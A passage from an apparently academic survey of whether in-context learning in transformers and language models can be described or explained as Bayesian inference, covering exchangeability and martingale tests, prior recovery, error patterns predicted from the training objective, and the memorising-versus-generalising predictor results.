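Falck and colleagues concede part of this objection. They note that the theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't treat the examples in a prompt as exchangeable, and that language models learn from text in which order matters. But they reply that the theory's further assumptions make its predictor behave much like one that treats the examples as exchangeable. More generally, they argue that a predictor that learns efficiently from exchangeable data probably has to treat the data as exchangeable. They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of tosses from coins with random biases. This brought the model closer to passing their checks, but it still failed some.

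The objection is right that Falck and colleagues refuted only the claim that these models treat such lists as exchangeable, which is narrower than the Bayesian account. But the objection attributes the models' drift to a certain kind of list in their training text, so anyone who relies on it should be able to name that kind of list and predict which way the models will drift. Otherwise the theorist is free to choose weights for whole sequences, so the three-guess proof applies again.

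Prior-data fitted networks avoid the objection because their designers train them on exchangeable datasets. Aswadi and colleagues review attempts to test the best known of these, TabPFN, which makes predictions from small tables of data. Nagler and Rügamer found in 2025 that TabPFN violates the martingale property. They used it only for the first prediction, then switched to a rule that satisfies the property. Another group found that TabPFN also violates a looser condition, which only requires the drift to fade over time. Even so, the uncertainty ranges derived from its continuations contained the true value about as often as they should. Checks of a further condition have been inconclusive because they need too many samples. So training on exchangeable data doesn't guarantee that a network passes these tests, and a network that fails may still be close enough to a Bayesian predictor to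 be useful.

Some researchers try to make language models fit the Bayesian assumptions. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) calls models' sensitivity to position a clear violation of exchangeability. Its method encourages predictions that don't depend on order and discards generated data that look non-Bayesian. This may give better estimates of uncertainty, but the remaining data can't be used as evidence that the model is Bayesian. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) builds on the work of Falck and colleagues and stresses that a model gains from satisfying the martingale property, because its predictions then behave as if they came from a latent variable with a distribution that plays the role of a posterior, even if no such variable was specified in training.

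The most direct reply is to accept the failures and measure how much they increase the model's log loss. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, split a model's excess log loss over a Bayesian predictor into two parts. The first is the excess that would remain if one averaged the model's predictions over all orders of the examples, and the second is the loss added by using a single order. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 for one order of the tosses and 0.8 for the other. The average is 0.7, so the first part is zero. Using a single order adds 0.031 bits for the first order and 0.041 bits for the second, an average of 0.036 bits per prediction.

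Chlon and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba. After 256 tosses, the loss of the model's predictions (mixed with 1% of a uniform guess) was higher than that of the Bayesian ones by 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. For sequences of four symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022. Most of the order effect came from the model's information about each token's position. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orders fell to about a twentieth of its previous size, and the loss rose only slightly.

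Small losses after 256 tosses barely distinguish a Bayesian predictor from any other predictor that counts heads and tails, so Chlon and colleagues also looked at short prompts. After four tosses, the smaller model was closer to the Bayesian predictor than to one that uses the observed share of heads. But it was only marginally closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the rule of adding one to each count, and for longer prompts this difference vanished or changed sign. They point out that the add-one rule is itself a posterior predictive, for a uniform prior. Their comparison therefore shows that the model gives some probability to outcomes that haven't yet appeared in the prompt, as the add-one rule also does.

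Regression gave a more informative comparison. A least-squares fit can predict the central value well, but it ignores uncertainty about the coefficients, so it doesn't widen the predicted range where it should. With four examples, the smaller model's predictions were 0.77 bits from the Bayesian distribution and 1.43 bits from the least-squares one. The predictions reflected some of the extra uncertainty but were still far from the Bayesian ones.

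These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. An excess of 0.020 bits per toss is small for a single prediction, but it would add up to 2 bits over 100 tosses if it stayed at that level. With 200 continuations of that length, a statistician could easily tell the model from the Bayesian predictor. Chlon and colleagues score each prediction on its own, while Falck and colleagues let the errors feed back into the prompt.

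Chlon and colleagues agree that order effects rule out an exact match with any posterior predictive for exchangeable data, but they argue that the models predict nearly as well as a Bayesian would. An experiment could refute that claim, and some of their own results cast some doubt on it. When a model had to answer questions from an unordered set of documents, averaging over orders reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5 but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1. However, the claim is about performance, so any good predictor would satisfy it, whether or not it was Bayesian.

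### Recovering the prior from a model's answers

A researcher who doesn't know a model's prior can still estimate it from some of the model's answers and use that estimate to predict the rest. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this for guesses about pharaohs' reigns. For transformers, Aswadi and colleagues do it with predictive Monte Carlo, which recovers the implied prior and posterior from the model's own long continuations.

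Their regression example shows why single predictions aren't enough. It has two coefficients and one observation, with inputs (1, 1) and output 1, so the coefficients should add up to about 1. One prior is a bell curve for both coefficients, which makes an even split the most likely. Under the other prior, each coefficient is likely to be either close to zero or large, so one of them probably accounts for the whole output, but the observation doesn't show which. Both posteriors have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 on average for a new input of (1, −1), and comparing average predictions reveals no difference. But under the second posterior, the output is likely to be near 1 or −1 rather than 0.

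Predictive Monte Carlo distinguishes the two cases. The model generates many more outputs, and the researcher fits coefficients to each completed dataset. The fitted coefficients form a single cloud around (0.5, 0.5) in the first case and two clouds, near (1, 0) and (0, 1), in the second.

Aswadi and colleagues argue that when the recovered prior and posterior both match the exact ones, the model has learned the training prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. The second conclusion is less of a discovery than it appears, because if a model's joint distribution is exactly exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that its implied posterior follows from its implied prior by Bayes' rule. The experiments can establish that the joint distribution is close enough to exchangeable for the method to work and that the prior is the one from training, either of which could have been false.

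One transformer was trained on draws from eight urns, each with its own mix of 12 kinds of ball. The recovered prior matched the eight urns, and the posterior matched the exact one for familiar prompts. The result for an unfamiliar prompt was similar. There was a mismatch on an unfamiliar regression prompt, but it remains unexplained because the method's assumptions may have failed there. The method can therefore confirm a Bayesian description more easily than it can refute one.

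The approach can be adapted to some data in which order matters, if one can state how it matters. In a Markov chain, the probability of a sequence depends only on its first state and on how many times each state follows each state. The sequences AABAB and ABAAB both begin with A, and both contain one step from A to A, two from A to B and one from B to A. Anyone who is sure that the data come from some Markov chain must therefore give the two sequences the same probability, whatever the prior. Aswadi and colleagues used this weaker symmetry to recover the prior and posterior of a transformer trained on four such chains, though the match was less clear than for the urns.

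It is unknown whether the method works for large language models. The drift that Falck and colleagues observed in Llama 2 and Mistral would make it unreliable even for a simple coin. If the generated tosses move steadily towards heads or tails, the final share of heads depends on the drift as well as on the model's uncertainty about the coin, so a researcher would be wrong to treat that share as a sample from the posterior.

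## Does a Bayesian account explain in-context learning or only describe it?

If a Bayesian model correctly predicts how a network will respond to new prompts, one could take the model as a summary of the network's behaviour, as evidence that the network behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule, or as an explanation of why it behaves that way.

In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel describe a task that helps to separate these readings. People see bars of different lengths and sort them into two equally common categories. The lengths in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, centred on 10 cm for category A and 12 cm for category B. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a bar of length $x$ cm belongs to B are $e^{2(x-11)}$ to 1, so a person makes the fewest mistakes by answering "A" below 11 cm and "B" above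 it. Someone who compares each bar with a remembered length of 11 cm gives the same answers without calculating any probabilities.

"She switches at 11 cm" summarises this person's answers. The Bayesian model also predicts what she would do in other conditions. For example, if A became three times as common as B, the best cutoff would move to about 11.55 cm. If her cutoff moved there with practice, and also moved to the best place for other mixtures, she would be behaving as if she applied Bayes' rule. But neither the summary nor the model explains why her cutoff is at 11 cm. To claim that it is there because 11 cm is the best cutoff, one needs a process that moved it there, such as practice with feedback on her mistakes.

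Some philosophers accept only the "as if" reading of Bayesian models and treat them as tools for predicting and organising data. Zednik and Jäkel doubt that a model used this way explains anything, even when it predicts new cases correctly.

### The process that selects the solution

The best solution explains behaviour teleologically only if its advantages helped to bring that behaviour about. A match between the two is not enough because, as David Danks objects in a point cited by Zednik and Jäkel, people might act optimally by historical accident or because they have no other options.

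For animals, the process responsible is evolution or learning, and researchers usually have to infer it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the example of Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds each year and find them months later. Nutcrackers do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that relies much less on buried seeds. The comparison makes it plausible that the need to find seeds shaped the nutcracker's memory, but researchers can't test this by rerunning the bird's evolution without that need.

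Researchers can test where a small transformer's prior comes from because they know the loss, can inspect the data, and can retrain the same architecture on different data. When Panwar and colleagues changed which frequencies were common in the training functions, the transformer's preferences changed to match. This is direct evidence that the pretraining distribution caused the preferences, and psychologists can rarely get such evidence about a human prior.

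Repeated training also helps with Danks's two alternatives, accident and a lack of other options. A result that returns from many random starting points is unlikely to be an accident. Some networks may well lack other options, though. A single layer of linear attention can do little except a step of gradient descent, whatever its training data, so the architecture explains most of the form of its solution. The data explain details such as how far the step goes in each direction.

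The Bayesian explanation is weaker when training falls short of the optimum. Feder and Urbanke's two-layer transformers behaved like a Bayesian who did not know a fact that was true of all the training data. The loss explains why they moved towards the ideal predictor, but not why they stopped where they did.

The explanation also becomes weaker for prompts unlike the training data. In the regression experiments, the training sequences are themselves lists of examples, so training directly favours networks that learn from such lists. A language model gets little direct training in this, because ordinary text seldom contains lists of examples. Its in-context learning might then be a by-product of learning to predict ordinary text. On Xie and colleagues' theory, a model that has learned to work out what a document is about could use the same ability on a list of examples. If so, the loss explains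 why the model has the ability but not how well it works on such prompts, which depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

One can test a teleological explanation by deriving a surprising prediction from the supposed purpose. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the nutcracker study, does this for five language models on 11 tasks. Most of the tasks, such as reversing a list of words, have a single right answer that a simple procedure would produce.

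McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive the prediction that a language model will still do better when the answer is likely text. They treat the model as looking for the most probable output given its input, and rewrite that probability as

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output}) .$$

The prior here is over answers, not over latent tasks. If only one output is consistent with the input, the likelihood is zero for all the others and the prior doesn't matter. But a trained network will rarely estimate the likelihood perfectly, so wrong answers keep some probability, and the prior favours the common ones.

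Suppose that 30 is four times as common in text as 29, and that a model can tell neighbouring counts apart with odds of only 2 to 1. Given a list of 29 letters, it favours 30 over 29 by 2 to 1 and gets the answer wrong. Given a list of 30 letters, it favours 30 by 8 to 1 and gets the answer right. A model that could tell the counts apart with odds of 100 to 1 would be right both times. GPT-4's accuracy is 97% for 30 letters and 17% for 29, which fits the first model.

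Ciphers gave similar results. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The analysis also implies that rare tasks should be harder, because a model has seen too few examples to estimate the likelihood well. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, since people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13), but under 3% with any of the other 22.

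GPT-4's wrong answers were also informative. It changed "their names were chanted for security reasons" to "their names were changed", which is a more likely sentence. Given a message about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. If a model can get almost no information from the input, its answer should come mostly from the prior, which gives famous quotations a high probability.

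These results are good evidence that the training objective shaped the models' behaviour, because the predictions came from the objective and would make little sense for a system that simply shifted letters. They are weaker evidence for next-word prediction in particular, since McCoy and colleagues would expect similar effects from any system that models the distribution of text. The predictions also required assuming that the network's likelihoods are imperfect. That assumption doesn't come from the ideal solution, since an ideal decoder would make none of these mistakes.

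Even with worked examples in the prompt, the models still did better on common tasks and likely answers, so pretraining continued to influence them during in-context learning.

### What later models do

GPT-4's scores are now out of date. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found it far more accurate than GPT-4, but its success with ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It handled most rare tasks about as well as common ones, but a gap reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter.

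By 2026, short counting problems had become easy for models that reason. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting test in which six recent models were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. These results are compatible with the Bayesian analysis, in which the prior stops mattering once the evidence is strong enough, but a model that makes no errors can't provide support for the analysis.

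Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items. The models counted exactly up to a limit and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Reasoning did not change the median. Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, as a prior based on text would suggest. Others were off by a fixed amount. For example, gemini-3.7-flash made 47 errors past its limit, of which 32 were exactly 100 too low, and its last digit was always right. A preference for common numbers can't explain why a model would answer 317 instead of 417, since neither is round, so this kind of error points to something in the model's counting procedure.

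McCoy and colleagues conclude from studying o1 that a teleological analysis has to include every kind of optimisation applied to a system. That seems right, but it gives theorists more freedom in explaining results. After seeing how a model performs, they can attribute its successes to training on reasoning and its failures to next-word prediction. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would limit this freedom.

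### Recovering GPT-4's expectations

Ku and colleagues describe work in which researchers asked GPT-4 questions like those Griffiths and Tenenbaum had asked students, about quantities such as life spans and film earnings. The researchers then looked for the prior that, combined with Bayes' rule, best reproduced GPT-4's answers. For life spans, this prior was a bell curve centred on about 79 years. The priors for several everyday quantities were realistic and similar to people's.

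As with the students, a prior fitted to the answers only describes them, but its resemblance to real life spans is informative because the fitting procedure didn't require it. Training may explain the resemblance, since a model predicts text about people's ages better if its expectations are realistic. But training selects for the frequencies in text, which can differ from those in the world. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) cites a study of the colours of objects in which text-only models matched the frequencies in text more closely than they matched people's judgments of colour. This explanation is therefore best tested on quantities for which text and reality differ.

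Researchers have also used a method called iterated learning to study the priors of language models. Suppose three quarters of the coins in a bag land heads 20% of the time and the rest land heads 80% of the time. A Bayesian sees one toss and guesses which kind of coin produced it. The experimenter then tosses a coin of the kind she named, shows her the result, and repeats the process many times. If she names each kind as often as its posterior probability warrants, she will eventually name the 80% kind in a quarter of the rounds, which matches its prior probability. If she always names the more probable kind, she will eventually name the 80% kind in half of the rounds. Her answers therefore reveal her prior only if the experimenter knows the procedure she uses to turn probabilities into answers.

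It's also doubtful that all of GPT-4's stated probabilities come from one coherent set of beliefs. If they did, the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to 1, and those of other related events would satisfy similar identities. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgments systematically violate these identities, much as people's do. A recovered prior may therefore describe GPT-4's answers to one kind of question but not another.

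### The demand for mechanisms

Philosophers known as mechanists would consider all of these explanations incomplete. They think we explain a behaviour by finding the parts that produce it and how they interact. They regard an account of what the behaviour is for as at best a sketch, which becomes an explanation as researchers fill in the parts. For instance, we can know that 11 cm is the best cutoff without knowing whether a person compares bars with a remembered length or does something else, or what mistakes she will make when tired.

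This objection is strongest when applied to errors. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models the same lists of 3 to 15 items to count. All seven were first trained to predict the next word in large bodies of text, but they failed in different ways. Some of the Qwen models and the larger of two Gemma models often gave a nearby even number when the right answer was odd. OLMo's mistakes clustered on a few mid-sized numbers, and 99% of Llama's wrong answers on lists of common words were too low. The shared training objective can't explain these differences by itself.

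OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Ait Hou and colleagues could search it for the cause of the errors. They checked how often different numbers occurred in a sample of 50,000 documents, and which numbers appeared in the preferred answers used in later training. Neither check explained the errors. Access to the training data is an advantage over evolutionary explanations, but researchers may still not find the reason for a given behaviour.

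Looking inside the models was more informative. When a model answered wrongly, a simple probe could still recover the true count from its activations 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% with shuffled labels. The models seem to have encoded the count but failed to carry it through to the answer. The mechanism also differed between models that made the same mistake. Changing the output of one late layer corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-number errors in two Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma.

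*Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes another error that the ideal solution doesn't predict. Seven models had to judge which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. The ideal rule gives every position the same weight, but the models relied mostly on the last few letters when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, the weights became nearly equal. Measuring this bias requires the ideal rule as a baseline, but the rule doesn't predict whether a system will favour the end of a sequence or its beginning.

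A mechanistic account is also incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues' transformer, LSTM and Mamba all came close to the same posterior predictive on one-to-one mappings. A complete description of each network's parts would explain how it produced its answers, but not why the three networks agreed, which their shared data and loss explain. A Bayesian account can therefore explain part of in-context learning, provided that training selected for the behaviour, while leaving most questions about a particular network open.

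### Bayesian models as a guide to mechanisms

Zednik and Jäkel instead see Bayesian models as the start of a search for mechanisms, and think critics were wrong to judge the Bayesian approach by its first step alone. Too many algorithms could produce a given behaviour for anyone to test them all, so researchers need rules of thumb for choosing which to try.

One rule is to ask whether the system performs the same calculation that the theorist used to find the ideal solution. For the bars, that could suggest a mind that represents probabilities, or one that stores a cutoff, depending on how the theorist did the calculation. Another rule is to borrow algorithms from statistics and computer science. Researchers have applied both rules to transformers, though usually not under these names. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the steps of Bayesian updating inside their networks, and Akyürek and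 colleagues tried methods from regression textbooks.

Research on how people sort things into categories shows how the search for an algorithm can succeed. Sanborn and colleagues compared three algorithms that approximate the same Bayesian model. People's judgments depart from the ideal solution because they depend on the order in which people see the examples. This departure favoured the particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a limited set of hypotheses and updates them one example at a time.

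These rules only produce hypotheses. Zednik and Jäkel criticise neuroscientists who concluded from people's nearly optimal behaviour that neurons must represent probability distributions and combine them roughly by Bayes' rule. A stored cutoff could produce the same behaviour.

They also suggest an answer to the charge that Bayesian models are unfalsifiable. If two versions of a model fit the behaviour equally well but lead to different hypotheses about the mechanism, experiments on the mechanism can show which version to prefer. This helps only if each version is tied to a particular mechanism. If one Bayesian model is compatible with gradient descent, Newton's method and explicit updating, ruling out gradient descent in a transformer is not evidence for or against that model.

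### What agreement in predictions leaves open

Wu approaches the question through David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked how experience gives us the idea that one event causes another. Bayes' rule describes how confidence in a hypothesis changes with evidence, but it doesn't explain how the learner came to understand the hypothesis or show whether she can use what she has learned.

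Suppose a hidden task is either to copy a digit, 0 or 1, or to flip it, and a single worked example reveals which. Two systems each keep a correct record of the probability that the task is flipping, and report it when asked. The first uses this record to answer new questions, while the second copies every digit regardless. Their reported probabilities always agree, but the second is wrong whenever the task is flipping. Correct probabilities, whether reported by a model or read from its activations with a probe, therefore don't show that the model uses them to make predictions. This problem matters less for experiments that score the model's predictions on the task itself, because the second system would fail those.

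In the other example, both systems answer from a separate memory, but only one can set that memory from a worked example. Both succeed if the experimenter sets it. So a language model that flips digits when instructed to may still be unable to learn to do so from examples.

Wu accepts that small transformers can closely approximate Bayesian predictions, but denies that this explains where the content of their hypotheses comes from. In a regression experiment, the researcher can list the latent tasks before training begins. Xie and colleagues assume that a language model has already fitted its pretraining distribution perfectly, so the task of giving a person's nationality is available before the prompt mentions Einstein or Gandhi. The Bayesian account explains why two examples make that task more probable, but not how the network learned to distinguish nationalities from professions during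 pretraining.

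## Where does the division between what and how break down?

A Bayesian account can leave mechanism aside only if the training data and the loss are enough to determine what a model computes. In a well-known experiment with small transformers, the data and the loss favoured one predictor, but many of the transformers came closer to another.

### Transformers that miss the lowest loss

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regressions with eight inputs, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. Each task was a list of eight coefficients. Before training, they drew a fixed set of tasks from a Gaussian distribution, and every training prompt used a task from this set with new inputs and noise. They varied the size of the set between experiments, up to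 about a million tasks.

The two relevant Bayesian predictors are known in later papers as the memorising and the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor's prior is uniform over the training tasks. Since every training prompt comes from one of those tasks, this predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The generalising predictor's prior is the whole Gaussian distribution, which makes it ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25. It is the best predictor for new tasks.

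An example with a single coefficient shows the difference. Suppose the training set contains only $w = 1$ and $w = 2$, the noise has variance 1, and a prompt from the new task $w = 5$ gives the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10). The right answer for an input of 3 is 15. The memorising predictor puts almost all its probability on $w = 2$, the nearer of its two tasks, and predicts 6. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 estimates $w$ as $25/6$, about 4.17, and predicts 12.5.

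With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the memorising predictor. With more tasks, they came closer to ridge regression, which made them much better on new tasks and somewhat worse than they could have been on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues then trained on more prompts without adding tasks. For sets of about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks ($2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$), this brought the network closer to the predictor with the lowest training loss, as one would expect. From about 33,000 tasks ($2^{15}$), more training brought it closer to ridge regression instead, even though each of the 33,000 tasks had appeared in about 3,900 prompts in the shortest of these runs.

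Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because a Bayesian whose prior is the pretraining distribution would use the memorising predictor. The label depends on that choice of prior, since ridge regression is also Bayesian under a Gaussian prior over the coefficients. Aswadi and colleagues later found the same shift between the two priors when they recovered a transformer's implied prior from its continuations. So the transformers trained on many tasks did resemble a Bayesian, but one whose prior differed from the distribution of their training tasks.

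Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network just couldn't tell so many tasks apart. They blurred the memorising predictor's prior by spreading each task's probability over similar tasks, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor. They also trained a smaller transformer four times as long, in case it had lacked time to memorise, and its threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

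### A preference for simple predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues offered a Bayesian explanation of these results in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treat the two predictors as rival hypotheses, between which training gradually decides. Simple hypotheses start with an advantage, and ridge regression is simpler than a predictor that has to store every training task. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

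$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big) ,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors.

The formula rests on two assumptions about neural networks. One is that the loss falls as a power of the amount of training. Wurgaft and colleagues infer from this that a network makes less and less use of each additional batch of data, so that $N$ steps provide only as much evidence as an ideal learner would get from $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. The other is that a predictor whose shortest program has $K$ bits gets a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated $K$ as the size of each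 predictor's code and stored data after compression with standard software.

Suppose the complexity term is 50, $\Delta L$ is 0.01, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The two predictors are tied when $0.01\sqrt{N} = 50$, which happens after 25 million steps. If a larger set of tasks doubles the complexity term, they are tied after 100 million steps. A network trained on few tasks therefore memorises them early, one trained on more tasks generalises for a while and then memorises, and one trained on very many may still be generalising when the experiment ends.

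If $p$ is the probability of memorising after training, the network's prediction should be $pM + (1-p)G$, where $M$ and $G$ are the predictions of the memorising and the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, classification, and guessing the colour of the next ball from an urn. For each of 72 setups, they trained transformers on 11 different numbers of tasks. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 80% of the combinations of task number and training time and held out the rest for testing. In regression, the formula's predictions matched the transformers' with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was similarly good for classification and the urn problem.

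They conclude that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is. In their view, a transformer that generalises is Bayesian under the assumptions that it prefers simple solutions and has a limited ability to learn from data.

### Mechanism in the statement of the problem

The preference for simple solutions comes from the architecture and the way the network is trained, since the loss and the training tasks both favour memorising. The fitted $\beta$, which sets the strength of the preference, fell exponentially as Wurgaft and colleagues widened the small networks inside the transformer's layers. So two transformers with the same data and the same loss can have different priors over predictors because one is wider. Raventós and colleagues had also found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, lowered the number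 of tasks at which their transformers began to generalise, while extra layers or longer vectors raised it for small networks.

Marr's theory of the Fourier transform includes nothing about lasers or digital memory, but a theory that predicts whether one of these transformers will compute ridge regression has to include the network's width and training time. Anderson's rational analysis allows for computational limits, with minimal assumptions about them, but here those limits determine which of two quite different functions the network computes.

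The levels remain useful for a trained network, since we can still ask which procedure produces its predictions. But we can't work out from the problem alone that those predictions will match ridge regression, because the function the network computes also depends on facts about the machine.

The formula for the mixture is also not fully Bayesian, because $p$ is fixed during training and doesn't change with the prompt. A Bayesian unsure which predictor to trust would also consider how well each one had predicted the prompt so far. If she began with equal trust in both, the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10) would favour the generalising predictor by more than 100,000 to 1, and she would estimate $w$ as 4.17. With $p$ fixed at one half, the formula's estimate is the average of 2 and 4.17, or about 3.08. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from the training tasks and say that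 extending it to new tasks is an important next step.

### Whether fitted limits make the account too flexible

Bowers and Davis complained that Bayesian psychologists chose their assumptions after seeing the data. Wurgaft and colleagues did fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the behaviour they wanted to explain, but that is only three numbers for 11 training runs. An earlier method fits the mixture weight separately for every combination of the number of tasks and the training time. This would take more than 900 numbers for many of their setups, and the method can't predict behaviour for a combination it hasn't been fitted to.

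They also removed the parameters one at a time, and the fit got worse each time. Without $\beta$, the formula penalised complexity far too heavily, and without $\alpha$, it predicted that networks would memorise much too soon. This shows that the theory fails in its simplest form, which assumes an ordinary simplicity prior and an ideal learner, and that adding $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixes it.

The new predictions are a better answer to Bowers and Davis. The formula implies that behaviour should change fastest near the point where the two predictors are equally probable, and that the time until a network starts memorising should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Both predictions held in the urn experiments, although the last two switching times departed from the predicted curve.

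Other results required adjustments. The theory implies that a network should eventually memorise completely if memorising has the lower loss, but networks with a constant learning rate (the size of the steps in training) often levelled off before that. Reducing the rate during training helped, though in regression it helped when the rate had first risen over 500 steps and not when it had risen over 5,000. In three of the classification setups, the networks memorised small sets of tasks more than the formula predicted, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five for those three only. They report this openly, but it is the kind of adjustment that critics of Bayesian psychology objected to.

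Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, avoid fitted parameters altogether. They study the urn task in the form of documents. There are $D$ topics, each a set of probabilities for $K$ words, and every document consists of words drawn from one topic. The generalising predictor is the rule of adding one to each count, which gave 8/12 for the coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses. To memorise the topics, a learner has to estimate about $DK$ numbers. Even the best possible learner stays above the memorising predictor's loss by about

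$$\frac{DK}{2NT}$$

nats per word after $N$ documents of $T$ words each. By contrast, a learner that represents the add-one rule as a table from word counts to predictions has to estimate only $K^2$ numbers, however many topics there are.

With 32 words and 512 topics, generalising requires 1,024 numbers and memorising requires 16,384, so generalising should come first. One-layer transformers changed their behaviour at the predicted amounts of data for many values of $D$ and $K$. This answers the objection about flexibility better than a good fit does, because there was nothing to adjust. But the calculation assumes that the learner represents the add-one rule in a particular way, and Cagnetta and Christensen don't prove that a transformer does so.

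They also conclude that networks must switch from generalising to memorising as the data grow, unless something limits the network or its training. If that applies to regression, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may only be the number of tasks above which memorising takes longer than anyone has trained. Wurgaft and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that some networks were still approaching ridge regression, but were approaching the memorising predictor even faster. Neither group has trained a network on tens of thousands of regression tasks for long enough to see it switch.

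### Generalising as underfitting

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains the same behaviour without a prior over predictors. Turnbull and Simon analysed kernel machines, an older kind of learner that compares each new input with the training data using a fixed measure of similarity. Kernel machines learn the simple parts of a function before the complicated ones. Turnbull and Simon found that the simple part of the memorising predictor is close to ridge regression.

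A small case shows why. Suppose the only training tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the noise has variance 1, and $s$ is the sum of the products $x_i y_i$ in the prompt. The memorising predictor's estimate of $w$ is then

$$\tanh(s) ,$$

an S-shaped curve that never goes beyond 1 or −1. Now take a learner that can fit only a straight line to this curve. If each prompt has seven examples with standard Gaussian inputs, the best line is $s/10$. For a new task with $w = 5$, no noise and squared inputs that add up to 7, $s$ is 35. The memorising estimate is 1, the straight line gives 3.5, and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives about 4.4. The learner does better on the new task because it has failed to learn the bend in the curve.

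A single step of gradient descent from zero also produces the straight line, because it gives a multiple of $s$. A kernel machine has no attention layers that could carry out such a step on the examples in a prompt, but at this stage of its training it computes nearly the same function. So one researcher could describe the learner as an underfitted Bayesian, and another could describe it as taking a gradient step, based on the same predictions.

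On this explanation, the number of tasks matters mainly because a large random set looks more like the Gaussian distribution it came from. In an experiment with three inputs, Turnbull and Simon chose four training tasks that averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. A learner with fixed features made nearly perfect predictions on new tasks and had not memorised the four after a billion training prompts.

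They then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that matched the Gaussian distribution in mean and spread but differed in their fourth-order statistics, which describe, among other things, how heavy the tails are. The closer these statistics were to those of a Gaussian, the later the transformer began to memorise. When they matched exactly, it kept generalising throughout training.

The complexity penalty used by Wurgaft and colleagues does not easily explain this. All the sets contained the same number of tasks, so the tables that a memorising predictor has to store should compress to similar sizes, and the predictor's loss differed only slightly between sets. Their formula therefore seems to predict similar switching times. A preference for simple solutions may still explain the results, but "simple" would have to mean something closer to "made of low-degree polynomials" than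 "short when compressed". One has to study the learner to find out which meaning applies.

### Sampling and stored examples

Psychologists had a similar problem with people, who often depart systematically from the best solution. One proposal keeps Bayes' rule as the target and looks for an approximation that takes less computation. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, applied this idea to how people sort things into categories. The ideal learner weighs every possible grouping of the items seen so far, and the number of groupings soon becomes enormous. Their particle filter carries only a few groupings from one item to the next.

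Exemplar models are another approximation that takes little compute. They average over remembered cases, weighting each by its similarity to the new case. The remembered cases stand in for the prior, and the similarities stand in for the likelihood. Suppose a regression learner with a standard Gaussian prior has stored the tasks −0.5, 0.4 and 1.3. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) and noise of variance 1, it assigns the tasks weights of nearly 0, 0.03 and 0.97. Its estimate is 1.27, while the exact posterior mean is 1.33.

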